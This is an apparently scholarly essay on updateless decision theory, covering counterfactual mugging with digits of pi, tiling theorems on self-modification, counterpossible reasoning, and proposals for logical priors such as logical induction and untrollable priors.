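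Random selection also suggests a less exotic reason to pay. About half of all logical coins land each way, so an agent that expects to meet many Omegas, each using a different digit, will gain on average by paying every time. It doesn't need to care about impossible worlds, because the gains come from other digits that really are odd. But one commenter under Dai's post called this cheating, because it replaces a single game with many. If an agent will only ever play once, on a digit that is even, paying still has to be justified by what would have happened if the digit were odd, and commenters disagreed about whether there is a definite answer to that.

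### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

Slepnev objects that an updateful agent would choose to rewrite itself. This objection supports a fixed prior only if an agent with one would not also want to rewrite itself. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls tiling a rather severe requirement that eliminates many decision theories that might otherwise seem good.

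Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT when they wrote *Understanding Trust* in March 2025. Their framework pairs every self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 then follows. If we replace each modification in a policy with the matching pretence, and add the later choices that the modification would have forced, the policy's outward behaviour stays the same, so by assumption its utility does too. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still be indifferent.

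UDT 1.0 has trouble coordinating its own choices, which would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. One of the theorems rules this out by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. Demski and his co-authors admit that the theorem relies too heavily on this assumption. The agent trusts its later choices mostly because of what the theorem assumes about them, rather than because of how it makes decisions.

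Their final theorem reaches the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** modifying oneself has the same expected utility as pretending to do so while also making the later choice that the modification would have forced.
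- **Faith in joint argmax:** suppose the agent knows only that it will make the later choice belonging to the best pair of choices. It must expect at least as much utility as it would if it knew which choice that was.
- **Action coordination:** the later choice that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

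The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modification. By fine-grained fairness, this modification is worth the same as a pretence combined with a particular later choice, and that pair can't be worth more than the best available pair. By the third assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if its later choice comes from that pair. The last two assumptions imply that UDT 1.0 will make such a choice without any modification. So there is always an action that leaves the agent unmodified and is at least as good as the self-modification.

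Demski and his co-authors consider the third assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. So the theorem allows an agent not to know its future choices, but requires it to estimate their value as well as if it did. The proof also relies on the agent being able to reason about its own expectations, which creates technical problems that the paper doesn't resolve.

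*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated document with no named author, claims to weaken this assumption. It argues that an error in the agent's estimate can make self-modification look better by at most the size of that error. It also claims that the average error falls to zero for an agent that learns from repeated choices, though the agent could still make occasional mistakes. The main version still assumes fine-grained fairness and the limit on self-modification, and it also requires the agent's choices after different observations to be statistically independent. The document shows no sign of peer review, so its proofs need independent checking.

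A more serious gap for a logical prior is that the theorems in *Understanding Trust* evaluate every policy with one set of probabilities and don't explain where an agent's probabilities for unproved mathematical statements come from. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with this uncertainty "terrible", because its beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to think. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that a version of the theorem for UDT 1.0 would hold under extra conditions on the agent's reasoning. An even chance is a sensible estimate for an unknown digit of pi, but a complete logical prior would also contain the agent's early guesses about the rest of mathematics. An agent that recognised those guesses as arbitrary might well prefer a successor that ignored them. This is closely related to the objection that a fixed prior prevents learning.

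### Finnveden's counterexample

The tiling theorems also assume that committing now to a later choice is equivalent to making that choice later. Finnveden gives a counterexample. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play one round of a game in which either program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can choose a program that never pays or an updateless program that decides by its owner's prior. Under both owners' priors, two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. Neither side observes anything about the other. Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to choose either program, and that her own choice is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do.

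Alice's updateless program would pay once it is running. If it pays, an updateless program on Bob's side almost certainly pays too, so paying is worth about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4. Refusing is worth about $0, because Bob's program would then refuse too.

When Alice chooses between programs, her choice does not correlate with what Bob's program does, even though her program's action does. If Bob has chosen the updateless program, it will go through the same reasoning and pay whichever program she chooses. She therefore expects about $5 from Bob's side either way, and she can save $1 by choosing the program that never pays.

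Finnveden concludes that an agent following evidential decision theory would not modify itself to follow the most natural updateless version of that theory. It would want a successor that benefits the agents with whom the original agent was correlated when it made the change. Finnveden suspects that the same problem arises for an agent that is already updateless. Deciding whether to modify itself and later deciding how to act are different decisions, and the agent's prior may link them to different facts.

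The example violates fine-grained fairness, which requires a refusal to have the same value for Alice whether she installs it or her program chooses it. Installing a refusal is worth about $5, but a refusal chosen by the updateless program is worth about $0. Finnveden's case is therefore consistent with the tiling theorem, which assumes fine-grained fairness, but it shows that this is a strong assumption.

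One can defend the condition by saying that binding oneself to an action and choosing it later are two ways of thinking that lead to the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues hold that a fair problem does not reward or punish agents for how they think. But the difference may matter outside artificial examples. Suppose a person can either program an AI to take some action or leave the AI to make the choice a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with other humans' decisions, and the AI's with those of other advanced AIs.

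The example does not directly undermine Slepnev's claim that P's author would make it pay. Finnveden assumes that no agent predicts another, and notes that the updateless program would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had deployed. In counterfactual mugging, Omega does predict P, and it gives the author $10,000 only if P would pay, so the author has a reason to make P pay in this game. But this doesn't mean the author would want P to use the author's logical prior for every other decision.

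Finnveden argues that Alice's ideal successor should look for new evidence about which agents she was correlated with when she created it, and help them accordingly. Some of this evidence might come from reasoning alone, because Alice could know everything about how Bob decides and still be unsure how closely her decisions correlate with his. Her successor would then act on a conclusion she had not yet reached. Finnveden warns that such logical or philosophical uncertainty would lead to "all kinds of strange issues".

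## Can one say what would happen if a mathematical truth were false?

With a logical coin, Omega has to predict the agent's choice only if the digit is odd. It then hands over $10,000 if it works out that the agent would have paid $100 had the digit been even. But supposing that an odd digit is even contradicts the definition of pi, so it is unclear what Omega should work out. Slepnev's argument for a fixed logical prior assumes that this prediction has a definite answer, and that only an agent willing to pay when the digit is even can win the prize.

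### Changing the agent's code

Nesov proposed a method in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. His example uses the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5. Suppose that the agent's program contains a procedure, `Pi(n)`, that computes the nth digit, and that its strategy is

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

If Omega simply runs this program for n = 10,001, the program finds that the digit is odd and pays. This doesn't show what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the expression `Is_Odd(Pi(n))` with `false` and runs the altered program:

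`if(false) then Give("$100");`

The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. The altered program is an ordinary program and contains no contradiction.

Without a change like this, an agent could win the prize and never pay. The table shows how a designer who thinks odd and even are equally likely would judge three programs.

| Program | Result if the digit is even | Expected value if Omega runs the program unaltered | Expected value if Omega substitutes `false` |
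|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested a program that pays only if the digit is odd. If Omega runs programs unaltered, this is the best program to write, so even an agent that keeps its prior forever has no reason to pay when the digit is even. That assumption also invalidates a step in Slepnev's argument, the claim that writing the program P amounts to supplying a single bit, because P's author gains by having P compute the digit.

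Nesov thought that the physical coin requires the same kind of substitution, in which Omega changes the agent's record of how the coin landed. He acknowledged that the coin's result is a single variable in the program, whereas the calculation of the digit could be hard to recognise in the code. He answered that the question refers to a particular calculation in the agent, and that this determines what to replace. A distant digit is easy to isolate because little else that the agent knows depends on it. Far more depends on whether 1 is even, so he expected that substitution to be hard and unintuitive.

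An exchange in the comments shows that the answer to such a question can depend on how a program calculates. Someone asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Ordinary long multiplication gives 38, because it multiplies 3 by 3 and then 1 by 3. But a program that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it would still give 39.

### Dependence on the predictor's code

Dai objected that an agent's source code does not determine what the agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on Omega's own code. An agent that knew that code in advance and stood to gain enough would rewrite itself so that Omega's method produced the profitable answer. Dai concluded that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent across all such problems.

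For example, a program that always pays and one that pays only if the digit is odd both pay when n is 10,001, but Nesov's Omega rewards only the one that always pays. The proof that a UDT 1.1 agent would not want to modify itself assumes that a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour, so it does not cover this Omega. A defender of UDT can exclude such predictors as unfair, but then Slepnev can't use them to show that an agent that refuses to pay would want to rewrite itself.

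Another commenter raised a related objection about agents that check the digit themselves. If the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, because a correct verification would show that it is odd. Omega could ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but that question is about the agent's trust in its own faculties. A reply under Slepnev's post conceded that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

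Dai answered that he had noticed this difficulty earlier and that it did not affect his bargaining problem, in which a staple maximiser asks a paperclip maximiser for control of the universe. One can state that problem without specifying a prediction. To judge whether the deal is fair, the paperclip maximiser still has to estimate what the staple maximiser would do if the digit were even, but Dai regarded this estimate as part of the solution.

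### Avoiding the impossible case

The simplest repair is for Omega to run the agent's unaltered program on the input "the digit is even". Dai agreed that there is an objective answer to what the program would then do. An agent that can't compute the digit will treat the announcement like news of a coin toss, so its best policy is to always pay. But an agent that can compute the digit does best with a program that pays only if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, the announcement is false, so the program pays inside Omega's prediction and wins the prize. If the digit is even, the program refuses to pay and loses nothing.

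Nesov also suggested treating the position of the digit as random. Omega can then find out what the agent would do after an even digit by running the program with n = 10,000, where the digit really is 8. This involves no false mathematics, and a program can't gain by checking the digit. Always paying is again worth $4,950, but the agent only has to give weight to positions that Omega might have drawn, and a prior over physical events is enough for that.

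Dai suggested keeping Nesov's altered simulation and making the agent uncertain about its own source code. When the agent calculates that the digit is even, it can't tell whether the result is correct or it is the simulated copy with altered code. It should therefore act as though it doesn't know the digit, and pay. Dai had not worked out the details, and his original theory assumed that an agent knows its own code.

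Under this repair, an agent can pay while still believing that the digit could not have been different. But it has to distrust correct calculations whenever someone might be running an altered copy of it. The repair also doesn't support a fixed prior because, as with the physical coin, even an updateful agent has a reason to pay if it might be the simulated copy.

### Preferring the shorter proof

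Another proposal, made under Slepnev's post, is to compare the lengths of proofs. Any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". For an agent that always pays, the first statement has a short proof based only on the agent's code. A proof of the second has to establish that the digit is odd, which may take a very long calculation. Omega predicts the action given in the statement with the shorter proof. This gives the same results as Nesov's substitution for the programs in the table, and Omega doesn't have to choose an expression to replace.

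The rule may not work well if the digit itself has a short proof. Both conditionals then have short proofs, and a complicated agent may be unable to shorten the proof that it pays. One commenter asked why the agent should lose the prize for that. Another participant suggested that a logical coin must be harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This limits the rule to hard mathematical facts, but Slepnev's argument has a similar limit.

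Scott Garrabrant proposed a general version of the rule as an informal conjecture after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Sam Eisenstat refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always earns 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 earns 10.

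The agent finds no such proof and takes action 2. Intuitively, action 1 would have earned 10, since Peano arithmetic is consistent. But there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 earns 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have found a proof that action 1 earns 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can verify this search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and earns 10.
3. The agent earns 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
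4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent. The agent therefore earns 0.

Peano arithmetic contains no proof that action 1 would earn anything else, so the rule gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat traces the error to the backwards reasoning in the first step, from the action to the search that would have caused it. In a variant where the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, a proof of the intuitive answer exists but is much longer than the misleading one.

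*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the rule by adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof that action 1 earns 10 is then almost immediate, while the proof that it earns 0 requires Gödel's theorem. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. The post also acknowledges that the method reveals little about a premise that can be refuted quickly. By contrast, a mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is long.

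*Counterfactual Induction* develops the idea into a procedure that assigns numbers to statements given a false premise, but these numbers need not form a probability distribution. In one example, exactly one of four events must occur, and the rules allow a value of about 1/2 for every group of one, two or three of them. Each event belongs to three of the four groups of three, so under any probability distribution the probabilities of those four groups add up to 3. The assigned values add up to about 2. The usual expected-utility formula needs probabilities that add up correctly, so an agent could not use these numbers in it as a logical prior.

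### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) uses a different game to argue for paying. Omega asks the agent for $100 whichever way a coin lands. Omega also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. Either way, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 and one that never pays gets nothing. Leong infers that it is a mistake to consider only the branch one is in.

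Leong replaces the coin with a digit of pi by having Omega predict how the agent responds to an input that describes the impossible case. He argues that in a deterministic universe, the coin could not have landed differently either. We fail to see the contradiction with the coin because we lack information, and with the digit because we lack processing power.

A commenter doubted that the game supports paying in counterfactual mugging. Someone could pay here because it guarantees a better outcome in the actual branch, and still refuse Omega when paying only loses money. An agent following evidential decision theory could also earn $9,900 without being updateless, if it believes its responses to the two results are correlated closely enough. Leong's logical version assumes the agent can't calculate the digit. An agent that can would do better to pay only when the announcement is false, which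 earns the full $10,000. So the game doesn't show that an agent should keep paying once it has a proof.

The commenter preferred a card game that needs no special predictor. Alice receives a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then estimates which card she has. Showing a low card gives Alice the best result for that hand. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so her best strategy is never to show her card. A pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict could deal the cards, making the deal a mathematical fact. Alice then has a reason to ignore what she has learned about it, provided Bob can anticipate her strategy. However, she learns her card by looking at it, so the example concerns observation rather than proof.

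### Formal work on impossible premises

A counterpossible is a conditional with an impossible premise. In the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, all counterpossibles are true, a view known as vacuism. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, which seems false but is true under vacuism. Vacuism would also leave Omega without a prediction, because it would be true both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse.

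Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false, which one can model by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. Huang and Wen separate worlds that obey classical logic from worlds that do not. Some metaphysically impossible worlds obey it, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, so one can still reason normally about what gold would be like there. In worlds that do not obey classical logic, each statement has its own arbitrary truth value, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

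If all the axioms of arithmetic hold in a world with a false digit of pi, that world belongs to the second group, and nothing determines whether the agent pays there. If an axiom fails, the world can obey classical logic, but someone has to choose which axiom fails. The system allows counterpossibles to be false but doesn't determine which ones are.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, explain why decision theory needs an answer to this question even without logical coins. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking about an impossible case. They consider a graph in which algorithms are nodes and the agent's choice affects every node that depends on its algorithm. But they know of no general rule for how changing one logical fact should affect others.

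Their other attempt uses the version of UDT that searches for proofs, which can go wrong when it analyses a program other than itself. Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1, and that the program it analyses always chooses Low. Since this program provably never chooses Med, the principle of explosion yields a proof that choosing Med would earn 3. If the search considers Med before High, the algorithm identifies Med as the best action. It avoids this error when it analyses itself, because a proof that it will not take some action would lead it to take that action. Omega is analysing someone else's program, so this safeguard doesn't apply. Soares and Fallenstein think a satisfactory general method may not exist.

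*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a close relative of UDT, is more optimistic and calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But they don't yet know which, whereas Slepnev's agent has a proof. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that suits his purposes better. If P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, the internet's cryptography would fail. This conditional would still seem correct after someone proved that P and NP differ.

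### Which versions support a fixed prior?

Omega's prediction is well defined if Omega draws the position of the digit at random, or if it runs the agent's unaltered program on an announcement about the digit. Neither version gives an agent a reason to act on odds it has disproved. If the position is random, the agent needs only a prior over positions. If Omega makes an announcement, an agent that can't check it has no proof to ignore, and one that can check it should refuse whenever the announcement is true.

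Slepnev's conclusion requires an Omega that can impose the false value on the agent's reasoning even after the agent has computed the true one. Nesov's substitution does this if the digit enters the agent's program at one identifiable place. The proof-length rule does it for simple agents and digits that are hard to compute, where its known counterexamples don't arise. In those cases, designers still have a reason to write a program that pays after proving that the digit is even, if they know roughly how Omega predicts.

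A complete logical prior would have to cover every mathematical statement, including those with consequences throughout mathematics, such as whether 1 is even. None of these methods gives a reliable prediction for these far-reaching statements. The argument from counterfactual mugging therefore supports fixed odds on isolated facts, such as distant digits of pi, but does not yet support a fixed prior over all of mathematics.

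## What would a prior over mathematical statements look like?

Between 2012 and 2018, researchers proposed several ways to build a prior over mathematical statements, many of them at MIRI's workshops. Every proposal has to depart from ordinary probability theory somewhere, because the theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi.

### The obstacle

Let A stand for the axioms needed to calculate digits of pi, and let B be "the 10,000th digit of pi is even". The third sentence is "A implies B". The digit is 8, so B follows from the axioms, and "A implies B" is a logical truth even if nobody has done the calculation.

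Suppose an agent is certain of A and gives B a probability of 0.5. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and the agent gives that combination a probability of 0.5. It therefore gives the implication 0.5 as well, whereas probability theory requires 1 for every logical truth. In general,

P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1,

so if A and the implication both have probability 1, B must too. The agent could instead keep the implication at 1 and lower A to 0.5. But it would then doubt arithmetic whenever it was unsure of a digit, and if it treated twenty digits as independent coin tosses, it would have to give the axioms less than one chance in a million.

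Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it gives tautologies a probability of 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Coherent assignments are exactly those one can get by choosing a mathematical structure at random and giving each sentence the probability that it is true in that structure. If the axioms hold in every structure that might be chosen, so do all the theorems, which means that even theorems no one has proved must get a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Many people have suggested requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B, but this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

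### Respecting only short proofs

In 2012, Benja Fallenstein proposed a concrete prior for use in UDT, covering the sentences of Peano arithmetic up to some enormous length. A "logical world" is any assignment of true or false to these sentences. Fallenstein removes every world that contradicts one of the first N theorems of Peano arithmetic, where N is also enormous, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. The prior is computable in principle, since everything in it is finite, and it leaves the agent unsure of anything those theorems don't settle.

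The agent then evaluates each policy by its expected utility in the logical worlds where it follows that policy. This requires every policy to have a positive probability, but a long enough proof search could reveal which policy the agent will choose and rule out the others. Fallenstein therefore added a rule that the agent must immediately follow any policy with a prior probability of zero. If the prior ruled out a policy, the agent would follow it, but Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about the agent, so the prior never rules out any policy. Fallenstein was unsure whether the equal weighting was useful and offered it mainly as an example to prove things about.

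Vanessa Kosoy used essentially the same idea in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. A fair coin decides whether each sentence is true, and the probability of a sentence s at "depth of analysis" D is

P_D(s) = P₀(s | there are no contradictions of length D or less),

where P₀ is the distribution given by the coins. The three sentences show how this works. Once the agent has accepted A and "A implies B", the coin for B leaves two possibilities. In one of them B is false, which contradicts the other two sentences. If the shortest derivation of that contradiction is longer than D, B keeps a probability of one half. If it is shorter, B has a probability of 1.

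Every provable sentence gets probability 1 once the depth D is large enough, and any sentence longer than D gets probability one half. A designer could create a logical prior by choosing D so small that no claim about distant digits of pi leads to a contradiction within that depth. But this cutoff depends on whether a short contradiction exists, which may have little to do with how hard it is to find. Kosoy's own decision rule uses the greatest depth at which the agent's action is still undecided, so the agent treats a logical coin as uncertain only if settling it takes a longer proof than ruling out the action.

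Paul Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) starts from a limited agent instead of a limit on proofs. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes related work with Christiano, in which a mathematician with finite memory considers only a finite set of sentences and their negations. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* sets out Christiano's construction in four steps:

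1. Choose the finite set of sentences.
2. Impose a weakened form of consistency that a computer can check between pairs of sentences in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a preliminary weight that is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Choose the probabilities closest to these weights that satisfy the conditions in step 2.

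The agent can be certain of A and undecided about B as long as none of the conditions connects them. The probabilities reflect only the relationships that the conditions cover, and the prior assigns no probability to sentences outside the set.

### Building a theory at random

Demski wanted a prior that covers every sentence and is fully coherent. One approach is to encode the sentences an agent has accepted as a string of bits and update a universal prior on that string. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) objects that such a prior treats these bits like any other bits, so it still gives some probability to "not A" after the agent accepts A.

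Demski's alternative builds a whole theory at random. It starts with no axioms and repeatedly draws a random sentence, with shorter sentences more likely. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with everything accepted so far and discards the rest. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

These probabilities are coherent because the process produces only consistent theories. No program can compute them exactly, since no general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A program can only search for contradictions and correct its estimates when it finds one. The estimates approach the right values, but the program can't tell how close they are. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant, which draws computer programs instead of sentences, and gives a computable approximation of it.

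Coherence also makes the finished prior unsuitable for logical coins. If we condition it on the axioms needed to calculate pi, every claim about the value of a digit has a probability of 0 or 1. Only statements that the axioms don't settle can have probabilities in between. The unfinished approximations give digits intermediate probabilities, but they lack the coherence that was the reason for building the prior.

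The preference for short sentences can also produce odd results. Suppose the process has already accepted that exactly one of the sentences a, b and c is true, and the three are alike except that a is much shorter. If it settles a first, with an even chance of true or false, then a has a probability of 1/2 and b and c have 1/4 each.

Another difficulty is that checking cases of a true generalisation never raises its probability above a fixed limit short of 1. Even after an agent has checked a million cases, "there is a counterexample somewhere" is consistent with all of them, so the process can still draw that sentence.

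Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther (2013) wanted a prior that could become confident in generalisations, so they adopted the Gaifman condition. For statements about the whole numbers, this condition requires the probability of "every number has property F" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0 through n all have F. Confirming more cases can then bring the probability of the generalisation as close to 1 as we like. But as Garrabrant and colleagues report, Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that this proposal has no computable approximation.

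A comment under Kosoy's post describes a related result by Sawin. It concerns statements like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, where a computer can check each case. If convergent probabilities approach 1 for all true statements of this kind, they must approach 0 for some true statements of the next level of complexity. The twin prime conjecture has the form of that next level: for every number, there is a larger pair of twin primes. Replying in July 2013 to Laurent's mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013), Demski wrote that participants in a MIRI workshop had decided the Gaifman condition was probably a bad idea.

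### Giving weight to inconsistent theories

Slepnev took his question to a MIRI workshop in September 2013. He wanted an agent that pays in a counterfactual mugging decided by a digit of pi but calculates the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over inconsistent theories that the agent's creators did not yet know to be inconsistent. He credits most of the ideas to himself and Christiano.

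An initial attempt used a random process like Demski's that rejected a new axiom only if it led to a short proof of a contradiction. The process could get stuck, because adding either an axiom or its negation might lead to such a proof. Adjusting earlier probabilities to get unstuck might make them oscillate forever.

Next they scored each theory by the share of consistency conditions it satisfied, and gave each statement the score of the highest-scoring theory containing it. One statement would then "counterfactually imply" another if adding the second to the first didn't lower the score. But Peano arithmetic would counterfactually imply both its own consistency and its own inconsistency, because adding either one gives a theory with a perfect score.

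The attempt that worked uses proofs instead of theories as the basic objects. It generates proofs at random, with longer ones less likely, and discards the invalid ones. It then considers only the proofs that derive some utility from action a. The probability that a leads to utility u is the share of these that end in "if the agent does a, the utility is u". For example, suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's probability, and only two valid proofs derive a utility from a. One has 20 symbols, and the other has 30 and derives a different utility. The utility with the shorter proof then has a probability of about 0.999.

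The method also works with an inconsistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. Absurd conclusions have little effect because their proofs are long, as under the proof-length rule. The prior is a set of weights on such theories. A program can estimate the probabilities to any desired accuracy by sampling finitely many proofs.

An agent that gives equal weight to "even" and "odd" would still bet without calculating the digit. It would accept a bet that wins $200 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd, because the expected gain is $50. Slepnev fixes this with Dai's idea of having the agent choose which program to run next. A program that calculates the digit and accepts the bet only if the digit is even gains $200 in one theory and loses nothing in the other, for an expected gain of $100. Each theory has a short proof of its outcome,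 because its added axiom specifies what the calculation will return.

Slepnev named the resulting algorithm UDT1.5 and claimed that it solves his original problem "given a suitable prior". The algorithm showed that an agent can maximise expected utility over theories that contradict each other and themselves, but left open which theories to include and how to weight them. He was also unsure whether uncertainty about inconsistent theories is separate from uncertainty about physical worlds or whether one notion could cover both.

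### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues described how a reasoner's probabilities should improve over time instead of specifying one distribution. Their reasoner has access to a slow process that proves theorems one after another. Each day, the reasoner publishes a probability for every sentence, which they treat as a market price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

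The traders in this market are programs that calculate their trades in polynomial time. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can earn unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. This weakens the older requirement that no set of bets should guarantee a loss to a rational person, because it considers only opponents with limited computing power instead of allowing for opponents who see every logical relationship.

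Suppose the market keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell one share in each, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average profit of 20 cents per share. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance. The prices can reach this level long before anyone has calculated the digits.

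Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm that meets the criterion, and they show that the criterion implies many other properties. The algorithm's probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. It learns patterns among mathematical statements faster than the theorem prover can verify them, and it learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. They acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take.

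These guarantees barely constrain the prices on any particular day. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite time, so we could replace the first million days' prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor. But a fixed prior would have to be the prices on one particular day, and on an early day those might be absurd. For example, the inductor might give probabilities near 1 to two statements that contradict each other, because traders have not yet had time to exploit the mistake.

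The prices on a late day are better, but by then the inductor has learned facts that a logical prior should leave uncertain. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* illustrates this with the 10^100th binary digit of pi. On day 10, the inductor's probability that this digit is 0 is at best about 50%. By about day 10^100, it is close to 0% or 100%, because some traders have had time to calculate the digit. The inductor never updates on the result in a separate step that a designer could leave out. We also can't query it for the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out differently.

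Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin logical prior. Calculating it more precisely must not bring in new mathematical facts. It must also describe the consequences of policies well enough to choose between them, and let the agent benefit from later calculations. He contrasts it with a "small" prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent works out once and uses to decide what to compute next. An agent with a small prior is trivially stable, but its designer might only be able to say that it does whatever seemed best at the start.

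### Selected proofs

UDT would be easier to apply if one distribution covered all of mathematics and the agent could learn theorems by ordinary updating. The agent could then use that distribution to evaluate every policy, including policies that respond to future proofs. Demski constructed a candidate distribution in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016). Like his earlier prior, it is built by drawing sentences at random, but a sentence is rejected only if it conflicts with the accepted ones under a decidable logic of provability. This logic covers "and", "or", "not" and general facts about what is provable, but not the rest of each sentence's content.

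Because a program can always check this weaker kind of consistency, it can compute the probabilities to any accuracy. The agent learns by updating on the fact that a statement is provable. If it learns that exactly one sentence in some list is provably true, the probabilities of those sentences add up to 1. A proof has the same effect whether the agent finds it or gets it from a computer it knows to be reliable. Christiano had noticed that this can fail in other systems and called the failure the paradox of ignorance. Demski had not shown that the probabilities would converge as the agent learned more theorems.

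*All Mathematicians are Trollable* showed in 2018 that a troll who chooses which theorems to prove to an agent can push the agent's probabilities for many sentences up or down at will, without showing it a false proof. To lower the probability of A, the troll proves "A implies B" for a suitable B. This rules out the cases where A is true and B is false but none where A is false.

For instance, if A has a probability of 1/2, and B has a probability of 1/2 given A, learning that A implies B lowers the probability of A to 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. A second theorem of this kind lowers it to 1/5, and ten bring it below one in a thousand. The troll can then raise it again by proving theorems of the form "not A implies B".

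A suitable B always exists because the prior is computable. If every B that A provably implies had a probability above one half given A, a program could use these probabilities to separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which is impossible.

A fixed prior doesn't protect an updateless agent from trolling. In ordinary problems, its best policy is to respond to each proof as an updating agent would, so proofs of the same selected theorems would change its bets.

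*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists such manipulation. It treats the theorems an agent sees as random draws from a fixed distribution μ, except that each must be consistent with the previous ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If those rules leave a sentence φ open, the probability that φ comes next is at least μ(φ). The agent's probability for φ therefore stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ), whatever it has seen. The probabilities also converge, and they become fully coherent if the agent eventually sees every logical truth.

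This protection is weak for most sentences. If μ gives φ and its negation 0.01 each, a troll can still move the probability of φ between 0.01 and 0.99. Since the values of μ add up to 1, only finitely many sentences have a value of at least 0.01. One reader also pointed out that the prior never adjusts for a troll. It models the next theorem as a random draw, however one-sided the earlier theorems have been. Logical inductors also resist trolling because their prices converge, but they don't provide a single distribution for judging policies.

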